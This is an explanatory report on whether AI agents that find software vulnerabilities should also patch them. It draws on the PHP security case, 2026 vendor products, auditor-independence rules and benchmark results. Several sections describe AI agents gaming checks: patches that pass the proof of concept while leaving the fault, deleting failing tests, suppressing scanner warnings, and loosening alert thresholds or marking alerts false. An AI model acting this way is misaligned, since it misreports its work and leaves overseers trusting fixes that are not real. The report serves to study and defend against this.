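# Separating detection from remediation for AI agents in software and security operations

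## From finding to fix: the steps and who performs them

Separating detection from remediation means assigning them to different agents, programs or people. Detection is finding and reporting a fault, a vulnerability or an incident without changing the system. Remediation is changing code, configuration or access to remove the cause of the reported problem. Security teams used to get much of this separation without planning it, because a scanner or an outside researcher reported a problem and the programmers who owned the code repaired it. AI agents can now do both jobs in one run, so someone has to decide whether to let them.

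An AI agent here is a large language model that has tools and works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as observing the current state (a scanner's output, say), choosing an action, carrying it out, and reasoning over the result before choosing the next one. A model without the loop reads one prompt and returns one answer. An agent with code search and a scanner can report a fault, and one that also has an editor, a command line and write access to the repository, the shared store of a project's code, can repair it. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and concluded that researchers had built agents able to act, but had not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

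A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. A patch is a code change meant to remove the vulnerability. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. Developers sometimes suspect a vulnerability long before anyone has a PoC for it, as happened with PHP.

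### One vulnerability from start to finish

PHP is an open-source programming language, and a group of maintainers decides what goes into its code. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of websites use it. The vulnerability, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-109618, was in PHP's memory management. If a web request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could exploit this to run their own code without logging in. Most of the history below comes from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers.

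In discovery, someone examines the code and comes to suspect a fault. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024, and a PHP developer who was repairing one of the faults it reported noticed the first signs of another. This is a small point in favour of letting those who fix faults also look for them. The developers could imagine an attack but had no concrete way to carry one out, and they gave priority to other issues with clear impact. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working route to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on the server from afar. Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a notice from the day of the PHP release. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, also on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

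Triage determines whether a reported vulnerability is real, whether it is new and how severe it is. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a team member reads each report, tries to reproduce the problem and compares it with a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The test builds include sanitizers, tools that flag memory misuse as it happens. An OpenAI model, Daybreak Red, traces the proof of concept through PHP's engine, checks whether the claimed impact is accurate and identifies different reports that share a root cause. A person sets the severity. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, about seven closures for each publication. An agent allowed to fix everything reported would have spent considerable effort on faults that did not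 exist.

Diagnosis finds the cause of a confirmed fault. A crash shows where a program failed, but the mistake may be elsewhere. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind's repair agent. The crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the actual error was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. In PHP's case, the developers had much of the diagnosis in 2024, before they had proof of the harm, so the steps did not follow the standard order.

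The fixer then uses the diagnosis to write a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. PHP's security team developed several candidates. Some broke compatibility with existing programs, some created new ways to take a server down, and some would have forced changes to many third-party extensions. Tests can reveal each of these problems, but they can't determine which one PHP's users should have to accept.

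Validation runs the PoC and the existing tests against the patched code, which gives evidence of whether the attack still works and whether the patch broke anything else. The PHP Foundation's listed tools include sanitizer builds and reproduction environments for every platform PHP supports. The approver then reviews the patch and the evidence, and approves or rejects the patch.

PHP's fix was delayed at the approval step. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree on which trade-off to accept, and feared shipping the wrong choice. Work on a fix stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure and also blames a shortage of people. Greig is harsher, saying that officials took no action at all in 2024. On either account, a faster patch writer would mostly have given the team another proposed fix to disagree about.

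Deployment installs an approved patch on the machines that need it. The PHP project released four repaired versions on 21 October 2026, but each server's operator still had to install one. Greig reports that Cisco Talos, a threat research group, estimates that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. On release day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as containment, a quick action that limits harm but leaves the cause in place. The timing of a fix also affects people other than its owner. The software supplier Chainguard, which had the patch in advance, published it before the official release, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting.

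Confirmation means checking whether the fault is gone from the changed system. PHP's October fix was only partly successful. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, PHP issued further patches for seven critical vulnerabilities. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists among them an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, the name by which the October flaws had become known. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had each examined the problem, developers had worked on it around the clock, and a person had worked on every patch, so separate finders and human review did not guarantee a complete repair. The case doesn't show whether one agent doing everything would have done better or worse.

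### Four roles, and what "separate" can mean

Those eight steps need four roles. The finder discovers the problem and reports it. The fixer diagnoses it and writes the patch. The checker tests the finder's and fixer's claims during triage, validation and confirmation. The approver decides whether the change goes ahead. One agent can fill all four roles, or they can be split among four organisations. In the PHP case, the finders in August were outsiders using AI models, while a small group of PHP's own developers did most of the work in the other roles.

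People who want these roles "separate" may mean different things. The simplest version is to have the same model check the patch in a new session, where it can't see the reasoning that led to the patch but still has the same habits. A separate model, from another developer or with other training, may have different blind spots, though nobody should assume so without testing.

Separation also applies to evidence, meaning the data the checker reads and where that data came from. Suppose an agent misreads a crash, writes a patch for the fault it imagines, and writes a test for that same imagined fault. A second model that reads only the patch and the test will probably find them consistent, and a human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary faces the same problem. Either might notice the misreading if they also saw the original crash data.

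Separate permissions limit what an agent can do without changing its judgments. If the agent that finds problems can read a repository but has no credentials to write to it, it cannot install a bad fix, however confident it is. The work can also be separated between people, so that someone who did not do it, perhaps from another organisation, is accountable for the result.

These kinds of separation can exist independently. Two agents can run on one model with different permissions, or on two models with the same permissions and the same misleading log. Whether the agent that finds a problem should also fix it therefore depends on which kinds of separation are in place. An agent that finds a fault, drafts a patch and hands both to an engineer with independent tests combines detection and patching but leaves verification and deployment to others, while an agent that also verifies and deploys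 its own patch performs all four steps.

### How the products of 2026 divide the work

Google's arrangement for open-source projects comes closest to a clean split between finder and fixer. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service dating from 2016, uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails. On 29 July 2026 Google connected it to CodeMender. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the sequence. When the fuzzer finds a crash, the system passes the crash details and the surrounding code to CodeMender, which explores several explanations in parallel and writes a patch. Tests in an isolated environment then check whether the patched program compiles, the crash is gone and the functionality tests still pass. Google engineers also review the proposed patches, but only as a temporary measure during the beta. The service covers memory-safety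 faults in C and C++ programs. It attaches the patch to the vulnerability report, and projects can opt out.

A crash found by the fuzzer is strong evidence of a fault. The fuzzer is a conventional program that works independently of the patch and doesn't try to diagnose the fault, and Kilian and Ingram put its rate of false alarms near zero. If the crash no longer occurs after patching, that is weaker evidence that the underlying cause has been fixed.

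CodeMender also works without the fuzzer. Earlier in July, Google began offering it to companies as a managed product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* describes how the agent in this product looks for vulnerabilities itself, builds PoCs in the customer's sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and writes the fix. In another Google service, the same agent only writes fixes. In the managed product, a language model judges whether the change respects the organisation's rules and leaves its business logic intact, and developers then review the code differences. In October 2025, when CodeMender was a research project with 72 accepted fixes, Google's own researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

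OpenAI combined finding and fixing vulnerabilities in one agent from the start. The agent appeared in October 2025 as Aardvark and became Codex Security in March 2026, according to a note added to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. It builds a threat model of a repository (a description of what needs protecting and from whom), searches for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce them in isolation and drafts patches. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says that, where feasible, the product also writes a regression test that fails before the fix and passes after it. If it can't write a reliable test, it records the gap in the proof. An engineer decides whether to apply the change. The before-and-after test is better than one that merely passes, but it comes from the same product that wrote the patch, so an engineer who accepts the patch on that test alone is relying on the product to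 validate its own fix.

Codex Security also confirms many fixes itself. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), by June human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically determined that over 500,000 were fixed. The larger number counts findings the system closed, and finding out how many of those faults are gone would require an outside check.

OpenAI has automated more of the process since the summer. On 30 September, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded to always-on review of commits, the changes that developers save to a repository, with fixes prepared for review. By late November OpenAI was also selling a Daybreak Defense Factory, which runs scanning and patching remotely and which OpenAI advertises as going from findings to fixes "at the push of a button". The fixes still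 go to the customer's team for review.

Patch the Planet combines the same technology with human review and repair. OpenAI started the programme in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits to help the maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), describes a pipeline in which two AI judges screen candidate findings for false positives, the findings are checked for duplicates, and an engineer then confirms them by hand. The engineers reproduce the evidence, reassess the severity, and develop and submit patches, while the maintainers control what is deployed. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed changes that a project may accept or refuse) and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. The same engineers may confirm a fault and write its repair, so the firm separation is between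 the engineers and the maintainers.

Anthropic's Claude Security likewise scans code and suggests patches. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Security* described a version that re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it, then puts a patch on a branch, a parallel copy of the code where changes wait for review. It can access only the repository that the customer opens to it. Anthropic stresses human review as the safeguard for the patch. By late November the product had moved its scans to the more capable Claude Mythos, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* now has Claude mark a finding as fixed once the fix ships. An engineer can also open a finding, start the fix and mark it resolved in a single session. Every patch still needs human review and approval.

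| Arrangement | Finder | Fixer | Checker of the fix | Who can change the live code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender | Conventional fuzzer | CodeMender | Isolated tests; Google engineers during the beta | The project's maintainers |
| CodeMender, managed product | CodeMender | CodeMender | Automated tests and a model as judge; the customer's reviewers | The customer's developers |
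| Codex Security | Codex Security | Codex Security | A regression test from the same product, where feasible; the customer's engineer | The customer's engineers |
| Patch the Planet | Security engineers with OpenAI's models | Security engineers with OpenAI's models | The engineers, then the maintainers | The project's maintainers |
| Claude Security | Claude | Claude | The customer's reviewers | The customer's developers |

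The last column hardly varies. In each arrangement, as its makers describe it, a person outside the company that built the agent decides whether to accept the patch. The arrangements differ in how many of the earlier steps one agent performs and in what information the person has besides the agent's own account. The column describes the intended design, which customers can undermine by approving every patch without reading it.

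### The case for keeping the roles apart, and for joining them

People who favor separating the roles argue that errors surface when someone other than the author checks the work. An agent that misunderstands a fault will carry that misunderstanding into both its patch and its tests, so the tests may never expose it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tried two leading models on six serious vulnerabilities and often got patches that passed the tests but did not fix the root cause. They want engineers who know the codebase to oversee the work.

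The first argument for combining detection and remediation is that findings now outpace fixes. OpenAI holds that the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, and that a report alone protects nobody. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, and that many now use the same model to write the patches. Combining the roles also preserves information, because the agent that found a flaw has already traced the code paths and ruled out wrong explanations. A new fixer must either receive all that or redo it. There may also be too few people to divide the roles between. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard in which fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code in 94% of the widely used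 projects studied.

Both companies still keep a human approver in the products they sell. They argue for combining detection with remediation, which leaves open how independent the checker has to be.

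## Why auditors may not repair what they audit

Accountants have argued for much longer than software teams about how independent a checker has to be. An outside auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are sound. If the auditor also kept the company's books, they would partly be judging their own work. Accountants call this the self-review threat.

### What the rules forbid

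The international ethics code for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), formally defines the threat as one that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made", or of earlier work, when relying on it for a current task. The definition includes work by a colleague in the same firm, so giving the task to a colleague does not by itself remove the threat. If the threat is unacceptable, the accountant must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or decline the work. To judge what is acceptable, the accountant asks what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude from the same facts.

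*Revisions to the Code Addressing the Objectivity of an Engagement Quality Reviewer* gives examples of safeguards. A firm might use different partners and teams, with separate reporting lines, for the audit and for the other work. It might also have another firm redo part of the work. The second safeguard covers more kinds of threat, including financial interest and intimidation, and presumably costs more.

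In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, proposed a rule that would have denied independence to any accountant who has a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, audits their own work, functions as the client's management or acts as its advocate. The current Rule 2-01 is less absolute. Under it, the SEC first considers these four points, including whether a service "places the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work" (SEC, 2021). Whether the accountant is independent may still depend on the facts of the case, as Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, pointed out.

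The ban on acting as management is closely related to the ban on self-review. An accountant who reports that a company's stock records are unreliable is making an observation. If the same accountant then chooses the new stock system, they are making a decision for the company and will have a reason to defend it at the next audit.

These principles predate the scandal that people usually associate with them. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was examining controls that its own staff had helped to run. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court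 overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist. The large fees, close ties and self-review were all present at once, so it is hard to tell from Enron which of them did the damage.

Scandals including Enron prompted the U.S. Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to LIMSWiki. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. Many of these are services whose results the auditor would later have to examine, such as bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit. Others, such as investment banking, raise different conflicts. According to the Journal of Accountancy, tax services remained lawful with the approval of the client's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit.

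Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, so they can't be independent of it in the same way. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The auditor may still advise on that activity after disclosing the past role. If the audit department has advised on something and later has to audit the result, its head must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise the audit and choose the staff accordingly.

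Audit rules leave more room for repair than the usual summary, "auditors may not fix what they audit", suggests. An outside auditor who finds a mistake in the accounts routinely proposes the correcting entry, and the company's management decides whether to record it. The rules forbid the auditor to make that decision or to later certify its own work. Applied to software, they would let an agent that finds a flaw draft a patch, but not approve the patch or be the only one to check whether it worked.

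### Money, commitment and blind spots

Defenders of these rules tend to conflate several reasons why a self-reviewer might go wrong. The reasons need separating here because only some of them may apply to an AI agent.

Money can push an auditor to report too many faults or too few. An auditor who sells repairs gains from reporting faults that don't exist and, once a repair is sold, from reporting that it worked. Even when no repair is for sale, a client who chooses and pays the auditor can replace one who brings bad news. IESBA classes financial influence as a self-interest threat, separate from the self-review threat, but a single engagement can create both. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against a subtler incentive, created by measuring auditors' performance by the number of findings they produce.

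Even without a financial incentive, someone who has diagnosed a problem and acted on the diagnosis has a view to protect, and may interpret new evidence in its favour. Two biases listed in the ethics code fit this pattern: anchoring, the tendency to misjudge later information because an earlier piece of information set the starting point, and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. Embarrassment probably adds to both, since the person would have to report their own error.

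A checker with no stake in the outcome can still miss an error if they share the misunderstanding that caused it. Suppose an accountant misunderstands how to record a new kind of contract and enters it wrongly. A year later, the accountant checks the entry in good faith and finds it correct. A colleague who learned from the same training manual may find it correct too.

No single safeguard addresses all of these problems. Central payment removes the client's hold over the auditor but does not improve the auditor's understanding of the contract. A 12-month wait gives loyalty and pride time to fade, but an accountant who misunderstood the contract before the wait may still misunderstand it afterward. To catch a blind spot, the checker needs different knowledge, or evidence that does not depend on the original interpretation.

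### Evidence from factories and audit firms

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

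The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned roughly half of a final sample of 473 plants to a new arrangement. They picked these plants' auditors by lot and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

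Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of the readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new arrangement. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

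Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. The result also counts against a strong claim that Duflo and colleagues take from earlier psychological work, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Changing who chose, paid and checked these auditors made a large difference, whatever attachments they had.

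The Gujarat experiment did not test a ban on repair. Under both systems, the auditors' job was to measure pollution and recommend controls, and under the old one they still misreported widely. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that forbidding a scanner to write patches, with no other change, would make its reports more reliable.

The experiment also cannot show which parts of the package mattered most, because the treated plants received them together. Reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that timing was not randomised. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, since repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. Some false reporting continued even with the whole package in place.

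Research on financial auditing is more reassuring about the influence of money. It often uses the going-concern opinion, a formal warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients hate receiving one, so an auditor afraid of losing lucrative consulting work should issue fewer. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant association between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to issue the warning, even after allowing for fees and opinions influencing each other. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* likewise reports no effect from non-audit fees among financially stressed manufacturers. Companies that paid more for the audit itself were more likely to receive a warning, the opposite of what one would expect if fees discouraged warnings.

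One explanation is that auditors have more to lose from lawsuits and a ruined reputation than they can gain from pleasing a client. Another is that going-concern opinions and the similar measures used in these studies lack the statistical power to detect harm. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this possibility and cites DeFond and colleagues.

Some also argue that doing both jobs improves the audit, an effect accountants call knowledge spillover. An auditor who has helped a company with its tax affairs has seen how its subsidiaries fit together, and may notice when the accounts describe them wrongly. A new auditor would have to learn the structure first. A similar argument can be made for letting the agent that traced a vulnerability write the patch.

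Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange examined both ideas using Australian audits and found that higher non-audit fees were associated with fewer going-concern warnings. Lost independence could explain this, but spillover could equally explain it if auditors who knew their clients better were withholding warnings that would have turned out to be false alarms. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing which companies later failed, not just how many warnings auditors issued.

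Even a perfect study of this kind would be weak evidence about self-review. These studies test whether money makes auditors keep quiet about bad news. In a going-concern opinion, that news is about the client's prospects, which the auditor usually did nothing to create. A coding agent that tests its own patch is much more like an auditor checking a system that the auditor designed, and the studies don't measure how many faults auditors miss in that situation. The reassuring results on fees are therefore little reason to trust self-validating fixes, which are fixes accepted based on the fixer's own tests or judgments.

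Some laws directly separate inspection from repair. In Texas, a licensed contractor may not both assess and remove household mould on the same project, and an assessor must certify after the removal that the contamination is gone. Homeowners can seldom judge whether they need the work, so an inspector who also sold it could invent a problem and then declare it solved.

Under 1992 rules on vehicle emissions testing, the US Environmental Protection Agency presumed that a state programme whose garages both tested and repaired cars was half as effective as one with test-only stations. In 1995, Congress stopped the agency from applying this discount automatically. The figure was a planning presumption and did not come from randomly assigning similar cars to the two kinds of station, so it is better evidence of what regulators suspected than of the size of the effect. Test-only stations also have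 a weakness, because a driver who wants a pass can shop around for a lenient tester, much as the plants in Gujarat could.

Separation also reduces the number of eligible checkers. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that the head of a company's audit committee complained to the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, about this problem. Only the largest audit firms can serve a big multinational everywhere it operates, and the independence rules had disqualified enough of them to leave the company without a choice. Open-source projects with a handful of developers face the same shortage.

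The SEC is reviewing its auditor independence rules, partly because companies and audit firms are adopting AI. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026) notes Hohl's view that the framework may need to evolve for AI-enabled business relationships. Hohl denies any plan to weaken independence and, according to the Center for Audit Quality, has said that the SEC would not propose a rule before 2027. Earlier changes have left some distrust. When the SEC relaxed the rules in 2020, two of its commissioners, Lee and Crenshaw, objected that the new text gave auditors more discretion in assessing their own independence, which is also a form of self-review.

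### What carries over to an AI agent

An agent earns no fee and has no client to lose, but training can create similar incentives. Developers commonly train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. If the score depends on a passing test or a report of success, training will favour whatever produces that result, which may include a patch that silences the test without fixing the fault. The internal auditors' warning about counting findings applies almost unchanged. An agent may report doubtful findings if it is rewarded for reporting them, or close findings too early if it is rewarded for closing them.

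The company selling the agent does earn a fee, and if its product finds faults, patches them and marks them fixed, it has a commercial interest in how many it reports at each step. Those counts include the 500,000 findings that OpenAI's system had determined by itself to be fixed. The customer's interests are usually better than in Gujarat, where a plant wanted a false reading, because most companies that pay to have their code scanned want to know what is wrong with it. The exception is a team that has to show a clean report by a deadline, perhaps to a regulator or a large customer. In that case neither the vendor nor the team is asking for an accurate report, so someone outside the transaction should check it.

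Repeat measurement would also work differently for AI agents. The Gujarat auditors knew that a second team might re-measure any plant, so they had a reason to be careful at all of them. An agent in use has no licence or bonus at stake. Its developer can train the next version on the errors that checks reveal, and the customer can switch products, but both take time. Until then, checking a random 20% of an agent's patches will catch errors in that 20% and give an estimate of the error rate in the rest, but it gives no reason to expect the unchecked patches to improve. A software team therefore can't rely on deterrence as an auditing scheme can, and may have to check every patch that matters.

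Commitment to earlier work is easier to avoid with an AI agent than with a human accountant, who can't forget having written an entry. An operator can, within seconds and at little cost, give a patch to a fresh session of the same model with no record of who wrote it or why. Researchers have measured some bias in language models towards their own work, so using a fresh session is worthwhile. The benefit is easily lost if that session also receives the fixer's summary (such as "root cause removed, all tests pass"), because it then starts from the conclusion it was supposed to test. The first session's reasoning may be useful to the checker, but the checker should see it only after forming its own view.

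By the accountants' reasoning, a second session of the model that wrote a fix is a less independent reviewer than a human colleague, because it can share the first session's blind spots. IESBA already treats reviewing a colleague's work as a self-review problem, even though two colleagues have at least had different teachers and made different mistakes. Two sessions of one model share everything the model learned in training. Their answers can differ because text generation is partly random, and a second attempt does sometimes catch what the first one missed. But if the model has misunderstood how a particular library manages memory, a hundred fresh sessions may all approve the same bad patch.

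A software checker can repeat a measurement easily, which most financial auditors cannot. Much of an audit opinion rests on judgment about matters such as what a building is worth or whether a customer will pay. Anyone with the code can rerun a PoC and see whether it still triggers the vulnerability in the patched program. In this respect, software is more like the Gujarat plants than Enron. However, the engineering colleges sent their own staff to take new readings at the plants rather than just rechecking the auditors' figures. A checker that only reruns the fixer's tests has not taken a new reading. To do so, it has to go back to the original crash or try an attack that the fixer did not think of.

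## How a fix can pass its tests and leave the fault in place

Most automated repair tests a fix with the same proof of concept (PoC) that showed the vulnerability was real. If the PoC no longer crashes the program, the fix passes. But a patch can stop the crash in many ways without fixing its cause. The same problem arises when the disappearance of a scanner warning or monitoring alert counts as proof of repair.

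### A crash in one place and its cause in another

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, makes mruby read memory outside the area it should be using.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the source code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine (VM) then executes them. When the code calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The VM uses the number of arguments to tell which layout it is reading, so the compiler and the VM have to agree on when packing starts.

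In one kind of assignment, the compiler and the VM disagreed about whether the arguments had been packed into an array. This kind of assignment has two extra items, a keyword argument and the value being assigned. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, because the extra items bring the total to 15. One line of the compiler correctly set the limit to 13, but a later line compared the count with 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler left everything unpacked, while the VM counted 15 and treated the first slot as the address of an array. The slot held an ordinary value, so the VM read from whatever memory that value pointed to. The sanitizer reported a crash in the VM, and its report contained nothing about the compiler.

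mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent working on the same vulnerability added a check in the VM, at the point of the crash, that the first slot really contains an array. The reported crash stopped and the PoC passed.

The agent's fix left two problems. The VM has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array (the PoC used part of a string) still read out of bounds. The second problem is worse because nothing crashes. If the first argument is an array, the agent's check succeeds, and the VM unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then computes its answer from the wrong values.

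Suppose the agent had also written a regression test, as OpenAI's Codex Security tries to do. The obvious test repeats the call that crashed. It would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so an engineer who relied on it would accept a patch that leaves the compiler's mistake in place. The agent would have validated its own bad fix without any dishonesty, because it mistook the crash site for the fault.

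Agents often make this mistake. Shen and colleagues gave 300 tasks from an older benchmark, SEC-bench, to OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It passed 97.3% of them, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. For 92 of the tasks, the original developers had repaired the fault outside those functions, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks still changed a function on the crash stack and passed. A fault can sometimes be repaired in more than one place, so some of these patches may be correct, but the SEC-bench score cannot show which ones are wrong.

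### Other ways to silence the signal

An agent can also delete the code that crashes. nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, had an overflow in the code that extracts details from encrypted connections. Buttercup, an automated repair system from Trail of Bits, removed the entire block, which eliminated the overflow but also a feature that people use the library for. Deletion is occasionally right, as when a program releases the same memory twice and the second release must be removed, so a checker can't reject every patch that removes code.

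An agent can also make the program refuse more input than it should. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two patches for a PHP bug. One repairs the logic as PHP's maintainers did. The other raises an error whenever the input looks unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test that the maintainers wrote for their own fix distinguishes them.

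These patches all change the program, but an agent with wider access can instead change whatever reports the fault. It can delete a failing test or loosen the result the test requires. Many code scanners skip lines marked with a special comment, so the agent can clear a warning by adding one. In operations, an agent that has to resolve an alert about failed logins can raise the number of failures that triggers it, filter the messages out of the log, or mark the alert as a false alarm. Each of these actions is sometimes appropriate, since tests can be wrong and alerts can be too sensitive, so they are hard to forbid outright. A team can at least require a different person or program to approve changes to the tests and alert rules used to judge a fix.

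*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls a patch that blocks the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. This goes a little too far, because a guard against an exploit that attackers are using today is worth having for a few days while someone looks for the cause. But the guard is containment, and the harm comes from recording it as remediation, because people stop looking for the cause once the report is closed.

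### What each layer of checking catches

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how many patches pass more than one kind of check. It has 213 tasks from 32 real C and C++ projects. They kept only vulnerabilities whose known repair lies outside the crash stack, so an agent could not find the right place to patch by following the crash report.

When building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues also had to stop agents from reproducing memorized fixes. Fixes to well-known vulnerabilities are public, and many are probably in the models' training data. On SEC-bench, about 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers' own. A new vulnerability has no published fix, so a score that includes memorized fixes overstates how well an agent will repair new vulnerabilities. The researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding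 code so that the historical patch no longer worked. They then prepared a correct reference patch by hand for every task.

The first layer of checking reruns the original PoC. The second tests the patched program on other inputs that trigger the same fault. To find these inputs, the researchers ran a directed fuzzer and then a conventional one, for ten minutes each. The directed fuzzer, which starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program and then branches off, produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four for the conventional one. The second layer catches patches that guard against the fault too narrowly. In RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex enlarged one list just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists.

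The remaining layers check whether the program still does its job, using harmless inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the correctly repaired one:

- The patched program must not trigger a sanitizer error on any harmless input. This catches patches that introduce a new memory fault.
- Its output must match the output of the program with the reference patch. This catches patches that stop the crash by changing the result.
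- It must pass every one of the project's own unit tests (small tests of individual parts) that the reference version passes.

The output comparison is the least familiar of these, but a bug in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, shows why it is needed. A loop skipped a damaged face of the model without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrote the loop with a new counter. That prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces and the layout of the resulting model, which a sanitizer would not detect.

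Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. Three were the leading systems from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest in automatically finding and patching vulnerabilities run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The others were general coding agents, including OpenHands, an open-source framework that can run different companies' models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven agents passed.

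| Agent and model | Original PoC | All crashing inputs | All security and behaviour checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (AIxCC) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck (AIxCC) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 |

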